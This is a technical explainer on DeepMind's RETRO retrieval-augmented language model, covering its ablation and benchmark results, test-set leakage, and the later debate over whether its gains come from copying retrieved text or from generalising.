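Most prompts are not exactly 64 tokens long. A prompt of 20 tokens would leave the first chunk unfinished, so RETRO would generate its first 44 tokens without retrieval. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?*, which reports NVIDIA's replication of RETRO, describes adding 44 padding tokens on the left so that the prompt ends where the chunk ends. The original paper had used this method for questions but had not described it for generation in general. To search again before a chunk is full, the program removes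 some of the padding as the text grows, so that the newest token always falls on a chunk boundary. The replication searched every 2 tokens when generating up to 20 tokens, and every 64 when generating up to 200.

Since each finished chunk becomes the next query, what RETRO writes affects what it retrieves. In an example from the original paper, the prompt is "Beavers are interesting animals that live near rivers. They build". Without retrieval, the model moves on to frogs, golden retrievers and kangaroos within a few sentences. With retrieval, the search returns passages about beavers, the model writes about beavers, and the next search returns more of the same. One passage comes back in two successive searches, and the text starts to repeat itself, with chunk after chunk describing beavers cutting trees with their teeth and swimming with their tails. Borgeaud and colleagues chose the prompt,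 so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how retrieval can keep a text on its subject. The same loop could also keep a text on the wrong subject. If RETRO confuses two people with the same name, its next query will probably retrieve text about the wrong person.

### How much each part contributes

To find out which parts of the design matter, Borgeaud and colleagues changed them one at a time, retraining the smallest model after each change. This model has 12 layers and 247 million weights, including the ones that represent the vocabulary, and they trained each version for 157 billion tokens. The scores are for C4, the collection of web pages used in the comparison of neighbours and continuations above.

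| Version | Bits-per-byte on C4 |
|---|---|
| **Standard RETRO** | **0.822** |
| No retrieval | 0.987 |
| Neighbours only | 0.950 |
| Continuations only | 0.895 |
| Encoder without access to the chunk that triggered the search | 0.829 |
| No relative positions in cross-attention | 0.826 |
| Encoder with 6 layers instead of 2 | 0.821 |
| Encoder and main network share token embeddings | 0.823 |
| 1 passage per chunk in training instead of 2 | 0.858 |
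| 4 passages per chunk in training | 0.847 |
| Cross-attention in layer 1 only | 0.827 |
| Cross-attention in layer 6 only | 0.823 |
| Cross-attention in layer 12 only | 0.831 |
| Cross-attention in every layer | 0.860 |
| Cross-attention in every third layer, starting from layer 1 | 0.823 |

Retrieval lowers the score by 0.165. The model gets 22% of this improvement with only neighbours and 56% with only continuations, so the remaining 22% appears only when it has both.

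The encoder's details matter much less. Hiding the current chunk from the encoder worsens the score by 0.007, about 4% of the gain. If the extra benefit of having both neighbour and continuation comes from checking how well a passage fits, most of that checking probably happens in the main network, which can still compare its own text with the passage. Tripling the encoder's depth improves the score by 0.001 and lengthens training by 20%. A small encoder is evidently enough for predicting web text, although tasks that require reading a passage carefully might benefit from a larger one.

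A single cross-attention layer in the middle of the network captures 99% of the gain. One at the very bottom or top does slightly worse, perhaps because the vectors at the bottom do not yet represent much context, and at the top few layers remain to process the retrieved text. Surprisingly, using cross-attention in every layer gives the worst score of all the versions with both neighbours and continuations, and the paper does not explain why. Using four passages gives a clearly worse score than using two, although the paper describes the change as bringing no substantial improvement.

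The paper gives one score per version and doesn't report how much scores would vary across repeated runs, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 mean little. The scores also average over all kinds of tokens, so the table doesn't show whether a continuation lowered them by supplying a stock phrase, a near-copy of the page, or a fact.

### How the influence of a passage spreads

Borgeaud and colleagues note that each token can depend on all the earlier sets of retrieved passages, although it reads only one set directly. Position 2,000, which predicts token 2,001, reads only the two passages for chunk 31. But at position 64, the first RETRO layer adds information from the passages for chunk 1 to the vector, and self-attention in the next layer lets every later position, including position 2,000, draw on that vector. A reviewer looking for the source of token 2,001 may therefore need to check all 31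 sets, or 62 passages.

In the toy case, position 11 predicts "1962" and attends to the passages retrieved for chunk 2. Through self-attention, it can also use positions 4 to 7, whose vectors contain information from "the tower in Seattle Center" and the other passage for chunk 1. If one of those chunk 1 passages had mentioned 1962, that passage could have supplied the year even though position 11 doesn't attend to it directly.

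When predicting the text of a long article, a model can use a fact it retrieved thirty chunks earlier without searching for it again or comparing every token with thousands of retrieved ones. An operator who wants to audit the text therefore has to keep the results of every search, not just the latest. The complete record is still manageable, and it lists every retrieved passage that could have affected the text. It does not identify which passage, if any, produced a given statement, since the statement may equally have come from the weights. Identifying the source takes a separate measurement.

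Attention shares are an unreliable guide to which input words influenced a prediction. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) explains that each layer of self-attention further mixes information from different tokens, so attention in a deep layer no longer points to particular input words. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review, still lists this as a major limitation of inspecting raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema propose two ways to trace information through all the layers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention shares of successive layers, while attention flow treats the network as a system of pipes and calculates how much information could pass from each input word. Both matched tests of each input word's importance better than raw attention did.

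These methods were designed for self-attention alone, and RETRO adds complications. The encoder has already mixed the 128 tokens of a passage with each other and with the current chunk, so the vector at the word "Seattle" may carry information from anywhere in the passage. A vector can also receive a large share of attention but contribute almost nothing. But the two passages in a set stay separate until the main network reads them, because the encoder never mixes them.

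The ablations suggest a way to limit how far information from a retrieved passage spreads. In the version with cross-attention only in layer 12, no self-attention follows it, so information from a passage cannot move between positions inside the network. Each prediction then draws on just one set of passages. This version still achieved about 95% of the gain from retrieval on C4, but Borgeaud and colleagues tested it only in the smallest model, and for accuracy rather than auditing. Passages could also still affect later predictions through the generated text. Once a passage has led RETRO to write "Seattle", every later token and search can depend on that word.

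## Predicting held-out text: the original results

The comparison of design variants above used only the smallest RETRO model and a shortened training run. For their main results, Borgeaud and colleagues trained RETRO models of four sizes on 419 billion tokens each. As a baseline for each model, they trained an ordinary transformer of similar size on the same amount of text. They then measured how well the models predicted held-out text, which they had tried to keep out of the training data.

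The RETRO models have 172 million, 425 million, 1.5 billion and 7.5 billion weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The baselines are smaller because they lack the encoder and the cross-attention layers, which add 30% to the smallest model and 8% to the largest. In each cell below, the baseline's score comes first and RETRO's second.

| Test | 172M | 425M | 1.5B | 7.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
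| C4, web pages (bits-per-byte) | 0.98 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.77 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| Curation Corpus, summaries of articles (bits-per-byte) | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.50 |
| Wikipedia articles from September 2021 (bits-per-byte) | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| Wikitext103, older Wikipedia articles (perplexity) | 25.62 → 3.32 | 19.29 → 2.96 | 13.98 → 2.53 | 10.65 → 2.22 |
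| Lambada, last word of a passage (accuracy) | 42% → 52% | 51% → 60% | 61% → 67% | 69% → 73% |

RETRO beats its baseline on every test at every size, but the gains vary widely. On C4, retrieval improves the largest model from 0.78 to 0.66 bits per byte. At those average rates, the probability the model assigns to a seven-byte word such as "Seattle" would rise from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 25.

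The paper describes the gain as constant across model sizes. On C4, the percentage gain is nearly constant, at 15% to 16%, but the gain in bits-per-byte shrinks from 0.16 to 0.12 as the models grow. RETRO with 425 million weights scores slightly better on C4 than the baseline with 7 billion, which has 16 times as many. Borgeaud and colleagues more cautiously describe the benefit as comparable to a tenfold increase in model size.

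### Most of the gain needs a very large database

Borgeaud and colleagues also ran the trained models with smaller databases. For the largest model, the scores on C4 were:

| Database size (tokens) | Bits-per-byte | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| 36 billion | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 180 billion | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| 360 billion | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 900 billion | 0.71 | 0.07 |
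| 1.75 trillion (full) | 0.66 | 0.12 |

With a database of 4 billion tokens, about the size of English Wikipedia, RETRO does no better than the baseline, so its extra weights don't explain the improvement in score. A database of 360 billion tokens gives a third of the total gain, and the last increase in size, which roughly doubles the database, adds more than two fifths.

Among the largest databases, the gain grows almost in proportion to database size. We would expect this if much of the gain came from test pages with a close counterpart in the database, because half the database would contain about half of the counterparts. A gain that depended on widely repeated knowledge would level off early, because even a small database should contain that knowledge. This evidence is only suggestive, since a larger database also contains better matches of other kinds.

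Later work with other models supports the distinction. Shao and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2 7B passages from their database of 1.4 trillion tokens, which lowered the model's perplexity on web text from 4.09 to 3.50. A database of Wikipedia articles alone lowered it only to 3.99. On Natural Questions, however, both databases raised accuracy from 26.6% to 34.6%. The benchmark's answers come from Wikipedia, which makes this a favourable case for the smaller database, but the results show that a database can hold the facts needed to answer a set of questions and still help little in predicting web pages.

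*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports gains with much smaller databases, relative to model size, than RETRO does. In its experiments, a database with one token per model weight typically gave 91% of the largest gain. For the largest RETRO model, that would be 7.5 billion tokens, a size at which retrieval had barely improved the model's C4 score. The 2026 experiments measured the probability of correct answers to benchmark questions rather than of running text. They also stopped at 20 stored tokens per weight, while RETRO's full database has more than 230 for each weight in its largest model.

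### How many neighbours are useful

RETRO trains with two neighbours per chunk but can use more when it is run. On C4, the largest model scored 0.67 with one or two neighbours, 0.66 with three to 20, and 0.65 with 30 or 40. Its score then worsened to 0.67 with 100. The smallest model benefited from up to about 10 neighbours and got clearly worse beyond 40. Later neighbours are poorer matches, which may be why adding too many worsens the score. Larger models seem better at ignoring the useless ones.

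The first retrieved neighbour lowers the largest model's score by 0.11. The next 39 lower it by only 0.02 more, although with all 40 the model attends to 5,120 retrieved tokens at each position instead of 128.

### The Pile, subset by subset

Researchers often compare language models on the Pile, a collection of texts from many sources. Borgeaud and colleagues tested their 7-billion-weight baseline and the largest RETRO on 16 of its subsets. They compared the results with published scores for three much larger models without retrieval: OpenAI's GPT-3 (175 billion weights), AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (178 billion) and DeepMind's own Gopher (280 billion). All scores are in bits-per-byte, and the best in each row is in bold.

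| Subset | Baseline | GPT-3 | Jurassic-1 | Gopher | RETRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 0.420 | 0.645 | 0.358 | 0.367 | **0.199** |
| Older books (Project Gutenberg) | 0.803 | 1.163 | 0.890 | 0.652 | **0.400** |
| Other books (Books3) | 0.792 | 0.802 | 0.835 | 0.706 | **0.653** |
| Medical papers | 0.588 | 0.690 | 0.579 | 0.512 | **0.419** |
| Medical abstracts | 0.639 | 0.625 | 0.587 | 0.578 | **0.542** |
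| Web pages | 0.771 | 0.698 | 0.669 | 0.688 | **0.626** |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 0.714 | 0.773 | 0.655 | 0.638 | **0.624** |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.869 | 0.888 | **0.860** |
| Court opinions | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.514 | 0.506 | **0.499** |
| Philosophy papers | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.742 | **0.682** | 0.699 |
| Scientific preprints | 0.742 | 0.838 | 0.680 | **0.641** | 0.714 |
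| Film subtitles | 0.974 | 0.932 | **0.879** | 0.894 | 0.930 |
| Patent backgrounds | 0.603 | 0.566 | **0.537** | 0.545 | 0.583 |
| Grant abstracts | 0.650 | 0.612 | **0.590** | **0.590** | 0.635 |
| Maths problems | 1.177 | 1.371 | **1.037** | 1.135 | 1.164 |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 1.200 | 0.946 | **0.857** | 1.081 | 1.178 |

Borgeaud and colleagues report in DeepMind's announcement that RETRO beats Jurassic-1 on 10 of the 16 subsets and Gopher on 9. It loses to both on scientific preprints, subtitles, patents, grant abstracts, maths problems and chat logs.

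Retrieval hardly helps on maths problems and chat logs. Borgeaud and colleagues write that RETRO does no better than its baseline on these two subsets, though their detailed scores show a slight lead. They suspect that the neighbours were unhelpful, because of what the database contained or how well the search worked. This is plausible for maths, since a passage that resembles an arithmetic problem is usually a different problem with a different answer.

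RETRO's overall lead comes from two subsets, code and Project Gutenberg books. Averaged over all 16 subsets, RETRO scores 0.67, Gopher 0.69 and Jurassic-1 0.70. Without those two, all three models average 0.72. Retrieval halves the baseline's score on both subsets. The database probably contains copies of much of this text, because programmers copy files between projects and out-of-copyright books circulate in many online editions.

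### The claim of 25 times fewer parameters

The best-known claim about RETRO is that it performs comparably to GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 on the Pile with 25 times fewer parameters, as Borgeaud and colleagues state in their abstract. The ratio is roughly right. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters are about 23 times RETRO's 7.5 billion, and rounding RETRO down to 7 billion gives 25.

Retrieval does not account for all of that ratio. The baseline has no retrieval and about as few weights as RETRO, yet it beats GPT-3 on 9 of the 16 subsets. Differences in the training text probably explain part of this, since MassiveText contains many books and a lot of code.

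The large models had also trained on too little text for their size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimated how many training tokens a model of a given size needs to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The estimate was about 4 trillion tokens for 175 billion weights, but GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher had each trained on 300 billion. For 10 billion weights it was about 205 billion tokens, and RETRO, which is smaller than that, had trained on 419 billion. The Pile comparison was therefore between a thoroughly trained small model and undertrained large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed the problem by training Chinchilla, an ordinary transformer with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computation as Gopher and a quarter of the weights, and it beat Gopher on every Pile subset they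 tested.

Comparing RETRO with baselines that had the same training is fairer, and gives the tenfold figure, which Borgeaud and colleagues limit to certain datasets. *Language modelling at scale*, DeepMind's launch post (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), likewise claims only "an order of magnitude fewer parameters". These parameter counts leave out the database. RETRO needs less computation per word but far more storage. Its database takes up 93 terabytes, while GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

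More recent estimates of retrieval's benefit are lower, though they measure something else. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) let models search the text they had been trained on. This improved accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, about as much as training with five times the computation. The accuracy gains persisted after the researchers removed test material from the searchable text.

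### Wikitext103 and the copied articles

On Wikitext103, the largest RETRO reaches a perplexity of 2.22, and the smallest, with 172 million weights, reaches 3.32. Gopher, with 280 billion weights, scored 7.75 on the same benchmark, and Chinchilla scored 7.16. Perplexities from models with different vocabularies are only roughly comparable, but it is not credible that the smallest RETRO is so much better than Gopher at modeling Wikipedia. The low score is a sign that RETRO's database contained text from the test set, which the model could copy.

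Borgeaud and colleagues removed the test articles from the Wikipedia part of their data, but other websites reproduce Wikipedia. One of their examples is the article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe. For each of its first two chunks, the search returned web pages with almost the same biography, so the continuations contained the next chunk nearly word for word. Such pages can pass the lenient 13-gram filter if they also contain enough other text.

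In a separate experiment, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the effect of the database more directly. They trained a small transformer on Wikitext103's training articles, then added an encoder and cross-attention layers and trained only these new weights. Without retrieval, the perplexity on the test articles was 22.96. Searching Wikipedia lowered it to 18.97, slightly better than the 19.54 they got with their own version of kNN-LM.

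They then changed only the database. With 1% of MassiveText, or 18 billion tokens, the perplexity was 20.33, so the much smaller but more relevant Wikipedia had been more useful. With 10% it was 14.95, and with all of MassiveText it was 3.92. The last drop is probably too abrupt to come from better background knowledge, but a database ten times larger is much more likely to contain a copy of a particular article. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the low perplexities partly to overlap that their deduplication had missed.

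### Texts that the database could not contain

Two of the tests leave little room for copying. One is the Curation Corpus, which consists of articles and their summaries. The model reads an article followed by "TL;DR:" and is scored only on how well it predicts the summary. The summaries were not in the database, and everything they report is in the article. Retrieval improved the largest model's score from 0.52 to 0.50, the smallest gain of the five tests. This small gain is reassuring, since a database should contribute little when the model has already read the facts.

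The cleanest test on running text uses 23 Wikipedia articles that people added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after DeepMind collected its data. The subjects include Hurricane Ida, the tennis player Emma Raducanu and a wind farm in Djibouti. Borgeaud and colleagues left out articles that overlapped too much with stored text, such as those built from standard templates. On the remaining articles, the largest model improved by 6%, from 0.65 to 0.61, which is a third of the gain on C4.

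Copying probably explains much of that difference, but perhaps not all of it, because a database from before September 2021 also holds less relevant material on these subjects. The gain is somewhat uncertain because 23 articles are a small sample and the scores are rounded to two decimal places, so it could be anything from 0.03 to 0.05. All four models improve, by 0.04 to 0.06, but this is weaker evidence than four separate tests would be, because they were tested on the same articles with the same search method.

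The saving in parameters is smaller here too. RETRO with 1.5 billion parameters scores 0.66, slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter baseline's 0.65, so retrieval helps somewhat less than a fivefold increase in size would. For the smallest RETRO, it helps about as much as doubling the size.

### Better predictions and correct facts

The September articles also show that a better prediction need not involve a correct fact. For the article on the Tokyo Paralympics, the database did supply a fact, the event's original dates of 25 August to 6 September 2020. Both retrieved passages contained those dates, and RETRO predicted them much better with retrieval than without.

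Another article covers the 2021 final of the All-Ireland football championship, between Tyrone and Mayo. Retrieval made RETRO much better at predicting "Tyrone", but the passage that helped was about the 2018 final, in which Tyrone had also played. No stored passage could have reported who reached the 2021 final, and if Tyrone had been knocked out, the same passage would have favoured the wrong team. Bits-per-byte improves in the same way whether a retrieved passage states the relevant fact or only happens to favour the right word.

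The measure also averages over every word. Suppose retrieval raises the probability of "Seattle" from 1/128 to 1/2. That saves 6 bits, or 0.04 bits-per-byte if the word appears in a 150-byte passage. Slightly better predictions of the other words in the passage could produce the same improvement without the model getting any more facts right.

Ordinary language models that predict text better also tend to be more factually accurate. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (2023) introduced FACTOR, a test of whether a model gives a true statement a higher probability than false variants of it. Models with lower perplexity on Wikipedia generally scored higher, but there were exceptions. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had a slightly lower perplexity than OPT, with 66 billion (7.4 against 7.6), but gave the true statement the highest probability in 53.5% of cases,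 against 57.7% for OPT. A difference of a few per cent in prediction, like RETRO's on the September articles, is therefore a poor guide to factual accuracy.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found no correlation between the perplexity of model-written texts, a measure of their fluency, and the share of their claims that were correct.

A retrieved passage can make wrong answers more likely along with the right one, so raising the probability of the right answer doesn't always improve accuracy. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer most in small, lightly trained models, but it improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions most in larger models with more training.

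Prediction tests are better evidence about memory, because if the score improves with a larger database while the weights stay the same, the model must be using information from the added text. But that information may also be in the weights. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* tested this by filling the database with text on which the models had already trained. For models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, this gave 72% to 92% of the gain from a database of new text. Retrieval can therefore help with information from a model's own training text, whether the weights don't store it or store it too weakly to use. RETRO trained on samples from the collection it searches, so its gains on C4 don't show how much of the retrieved information was already in its weights.

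## Copying or generalising: token-by-token analyses

Copied articles explain RETRO's implausibly low perplexity on Wikitext103, but they don't show whether the model can do more with a retrieved passage than repeat it. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that it can. In 2023, Norlund and colleagues analysed the gains from retrieval token by token and concluded that they come "almost exclusively" from copying. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups measured overlap differently.

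### Overlap measured by chunk

Borgeaud and colleagues sorted the test text by how much of it already existed in the training data. For each test chunk $C$ of $m$ tokens (at most 64), they searched the training data for the 10 passages most similar to that chunk. They then found the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shared with any of those passages. If that run has $s$ tokens, the overlap is

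$$r(C) = \frac{s}{m}$$

A chunk with nothing in common with the passages has an overlap of 0, and a chunk that appears in them in full has an overlap of 1. The filtered score counts only chunks whose overlap is at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} \ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\, r(C) \le \alpha} N(C)}$$

Here $\ell(C)$ is the number of bits the model needs to predict the chunk and $N(C)$ is the chunk's length in bytes. Suppose a test set has three chunks of 250 bytes with overlaps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90, and a model needs 200, 180 and 40 bits for them. The ordinary score, $\mathrm{bpb}(1)$, is 420/750, or 0.56. Leaving out the chunk with overlap 0.90 gives $\mathrm{bpb}(0.125) = 380/500$, or 0.76. The method works for any language model, which matters because ordinary models also predict text better after training on a copy of it.

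On C4 and Wikitext103, both RETRO and the baseline did better as $\alpha$ rose, and RETRO improved faster. On the Curation Corpus, whose summaries were not in the database, the gap between them stayed constant. RETRO still beat the baseline at $\alpha = 0.125$, where the longest shared run is about 8 tokens (the paper gives the limit as both "less than 8" and "no more than 8"). Results on the Pile were similar. Borgeaud and colleagues took this as evidence that RETRO generalises from its weights and its database together, and wrote that "only a modest fraction" of its gains came from leaked test text.

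This search is more likely to find a long copy than RETRO's own search, which must use the preceding chunk as its query. But the measure counts only the longest shared run. A chunk could consist of eight 7-token runs from the training data, each followed by one new token. RETRO could then copy 56 of the 64 tokens, and the chunk would still pass the filter.

### Overlap measured by token

Norlund and colleagues built a RETRO modelled on DeepMind's version with 425 million weights, and gave it a public collection of 52 billion tokens. Retrieval reduced the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) by 11%. The reduction ranged from 3% on Wikipedia to 42% on code.

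To find out where this gain came from, they compared each token with the two passages that the model reads directly when predicting it. A token belongs to $\Phi(n)$ if the longest run that ends with it and also appears in one of the passages is $n$ tokens long. $\Phi(1)$ therefore contains tokens that occur in a passage, but not after the same preceding token. $\Phi(0)$ contains tokens that occur in neither passage, along with every token of a text's first chunk, which has no passages.

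With retrieval on, the average loss at $n = 5$ was 6% of the loss at $n = 0$. Norlund and colleagues suggest that RETRO enters a "copy mode" once the preceding tokens match a passage. The 6% figure probably overstates the effect of retrieval. A token that completes a five-token match often belongs to a stock phrase, which any model predicts well. $\Phi(0)$ also includes the openings of texts, where a model has little context to predict from.

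Their other comparison deals with this problem by running the same model with and without retrieval:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{x_i} = \mathcal{L}_{x_i}^{\mathrm{RETRO[OFF]}} - \mathcal{L}_{x_i}^{\mathrm{RETRO[ON]}}$$

The difference is positive when retrieval helps with token $x_i$. Its sum over the tokens in a group was positive for every group that overlapped with the passages, even at $n = 1$. For $n \geq 3$, retrieval made almost no tokens harder to predict. In $\Phi(0)$, retrieval helped with some tokens and hurt with others, and the total was slightly negative. All of the net gain therefore came from tokens in the passages.

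### One sentence under both measures

Suppose RETRO is predicting the invented sentence "The tower opened in April 1962 and drew large crowds". The search has returned the passage "The Needle opened in April 1962 for a fair that drew visitors". Each word counts as one token, and the bits are made up:

| Token | Group $n$ | Bits without retrieval | Bits with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 3 | 3 |
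| tower | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| opened | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| in | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| April | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 1962 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| and | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| drew | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| large | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| crowds | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **29** |

The sentence is 52 bytes long, so retrieval improves its score from 0.77 to 0.56 bits per byte. The longest shared run is the four tokens "opened in April 1962". If that is also the longest match in the 64-token chunk containing the sentence, $r(C)$ is 4/64, or about 0.06. The chunk then passes the filter at 0.125, so Borgeaud and colleagues' method counts the whole 11-bit gain as evidence of generalisation. In the token-level analysis, the six overlapping tokens save 12 bits and the other four lose 1, so the whole gain counts as copying.

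Both calculations are correct. The chunk filter shows that RETRO does not need long copied passages to beat its baseline, and the token analysis shows that most of its gains are on words that appear in the retrieved text. Some of the dispute is about terminology. Borgeaud and colleagues describe the dates of the Tokyo Paralympics as a specific fact extracted from the neighbours, but in the token analysis they would count as overlap.

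Overlap also does not prove copying. "The" matches almost any passage by chance. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in a large collection of educational web pages had already appeared in the preceding text, within a window of about 4,000 tokens. RETRO's two passages contain only 256 tokens, but chance matches with common words must still be frequent. The model may also have to work out that "the tower" is the Needle before it can use "1962" confidently. Even a model that understood its passages perfectly would gain mostly on words they contain, because new names and dates are usually available there to reuse.

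The small loss on $\Phi(0)$ isn't surprising either. Probabilities add up to 1, so when retrieval raises the probability of words in the passages, it has to lower that of other words. Better evidence of generalisation would be a gain on words that a passage implies but does not contain. For example, a passage might give a person's birth year as 1950, and the article might say they were 30 in 1980. Gains of this kind would show up in $\Phi(0)$. Some tokens there did improve, but not enough to offset the losses on others.

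### Does the objection hold for the full-size model?

The reimplementation was far smaller than DeepMind's largest RETRO, and its database had about 3% as many tokens. It was trained on at most 2.3 billion tokens, against 419 billion for DeepMind's models. DeepMind's 425-million-weight model improved by only about 2% on C4 with a database of 36 billion tokens, so Norlund and colleagues worked at a scale where retrieval contributes little. A larger database might help more with non-overlapping words, but it would also contain more copies.

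The data contained many copies. The number of tokens per group jumps between $n = 64$ and $n = 65$, which happens when both the chunk just finished and the chunk being predicted are exact copies of stored text. Frequent training on such pairs encourages a model to learn to copy.

Using RETRO[OFF] as the baseline is less of a problem. Because it was trained with retrieval, it might do worse without retrieval than a model that never had it. That would make retrieval look too helpful, so a baseline trained without retrieval would make the result for $\Phi(0)$ more negative. The effect also seems small, since DeepMind's RETRO[OFF] models scored within 0.01 bits per byte of the separately trained baselines on C4, the Curation Corpus and the September 2021 articles.

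Shao and colleagues tested this with a database of 1.4 trillion tokens, although their model, Llama-2 7B, reads retrieved passages in its prompt rather than through RETRO's cross-attention. They compared their standard database with an unfiltered version and with one that excluded every document sharing a run of 8 tokens with the text to be predicted. The stricter the filter, the less retrieval helped with prediction, and they concluded that the benefit comes primarily from shared wording. Some benefit survived the strictest filter, which they attribute to passages with similar meaning. Those passages could still share runs of up to 7 tokens with the test text, so short copies may account for part of it. These results fit the 2023 reanalysis better than the original paper's "modest fraction", at least for running text. On Natural Questions, the filters hardly changed accuracy.

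kNN-LM shows a similar pattern. *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that retrieval improved the prediction of only 42% of tokens in Wikipedia articles, although it lowered the overall perplexity. When the model wrote its own continuations, human judges preferred the version with retrieval 49% of the time and the version without it 51% of the time. Large gains on a minority of tokens can therefore improve the average without making the writing better. But kNN-LM uses retrieved text quite differently, so the result may not carry over to RETRO.

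### Searching for shared words

If shared words account for most of the gain from retrieval, searching for shared words should help more than searching for similar meaning. Doostmohammadi, Norlund and colleagues (2023) tested this with their small RETRO in *Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. They first measured how much retrieval lowered the perplexity of each chunk. This reduction had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the number of tokens the chunk shared with its retrieved passages, but only 0.33 with the similarity of their embeddings.

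They then replaced the embedding search with BM25, a method from the 1990s that scores a passage $D$ by the query words it contains. In its usual form,

$$\mathrm{score}(Q, D) = \sum_{t \in Q} \mathrm{IDF}(t)\, \frac{f(t, D)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t, D) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,|D| / \overline{|D|}\right)}$$

where $f(t, D)$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the passage, and $|D|/\overline{|D|}$ is the passage's length relative to the average. $\mathrm{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, so a shared "Needle" counts for much more than a shared "the". The constants $k_1$ and $b$, here 0.9 and 0.4, limit the effects of repetition and length. In a passage of average length, a second occurrence of a word adds only 31% to what the first one contributed.

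The model's weights and its training stayed the same, and only the search at test time changed:

| Search method | Perplexity | Bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| None (RETRO[OFF]) | 14.00 | 0.984 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 10.87 | 0.889 |
| Sentence-BERT, then BM25 to rerank the top 1,000 | 10.46 | 0.875 |
| BM25 | 8.95 | 0.817 |

Perplexity with BM25 is 18% lower than with embeddings. (The paper gives the same drop as 13.7%, calculated as a share of 14.00.) In bits-per-byte, the gain from retrieval grows by about three quarters, from 0.095 to 0.167. A full BM25 search is slow on a large collection, so Doostmohammadi and colleagues also tried reranking, which gave only about a fifth of the extra improvement. Of BM25's four best matches for a chunk, just 22% were among the 1,000 nearest by embedding.

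The frozen retriever had evidently been missing a lot of useful text, but it is less clear what made that text useful. BM25 is good at finding near-copies, of which this collection had many, and passages that mention the same rare name, which are often about the same subject. Doostmohammadi and colleagues did not separate the two cases. They argue that BM25 is the better choice if retrieval is supposed to act as an external memory, which seems right for names and dates. However, they tested only how well the model predicts existing text, not what it writes itself.

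### How much overlap training needs

To reduce copying, Norlund and colleagues proposed training the model on passages that resemble the text in meaning but use different words. In later, related experiments, Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann added RETRO's encoder and cross-attention to an already trained GPT model with 345 million weights, then continued training it on the Pile. They trained ten versions, each with a cap on the number of tokens, regardless of order, that a retrieved passage could share with the chunk that retrieved it. At test time, they removed the cap for all versions.

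After 4,000 training steps, versions with caps of up to 32 tokens had gained almost nothing from retrieval, while those with higher caps had much lower perplexity. With more training, every version with a cap of 38 or higher reached about the same perplexity, the lowest being 5.6, while those with lower caps stayed at 10 or above. A model seems to learn to use its passages only if they help often enough in training, and otherwise learns to ignore them. The low caps may also have left fewer relevant passages to learn from, because the program replaced missing ones with zeros.

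The researchers then replaced one of the four retrieved chunks with another language model's paraphrase of the chunk that triggered the search. The model now reached its best perplexity after about 3,000 training steps instead of 5,000. The version with a cap of 32 also learned to use retrieval, after about 5,500 steps. The paraphrases added no new facts, since the model had already read the original text. Perhaps the familiar content made it easier for the cross-attention to learn which parts of a passage correspond to the text.

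The paraphrases raised the best perplexity from 5.6 to 6.1 but did not reduce accuracy on Natural Questions. Versions that had learned to use retrieval answered about 11% of questions correctly, roughly twice as many as one that hadn't. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann write that shared tokens are "clearly not the full story", and suggest that word order may matter too. These results don't rule out the original proposal, because the paraphrases were meant to keep much of the original wording. But withholding passages with a lot of overlap would probably produce a model that doesn't use its database.

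### Copying as a way to use stored facts

Copying is mostly desirable when facts are kept in a database. If the database gives 1962 as the year a tower opened, the model should write "1962", and if an operator corrects the year, the model should write the new one. A reviewer can also find the copied word in the database. There is some evidence that copying makes answers more reliable. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compares six models' answers to 839 questions, each with a supporting text. The models that copied more of the text made fewer statements that the text did not support. This is a correlation among only six models, which also differ in other ways.

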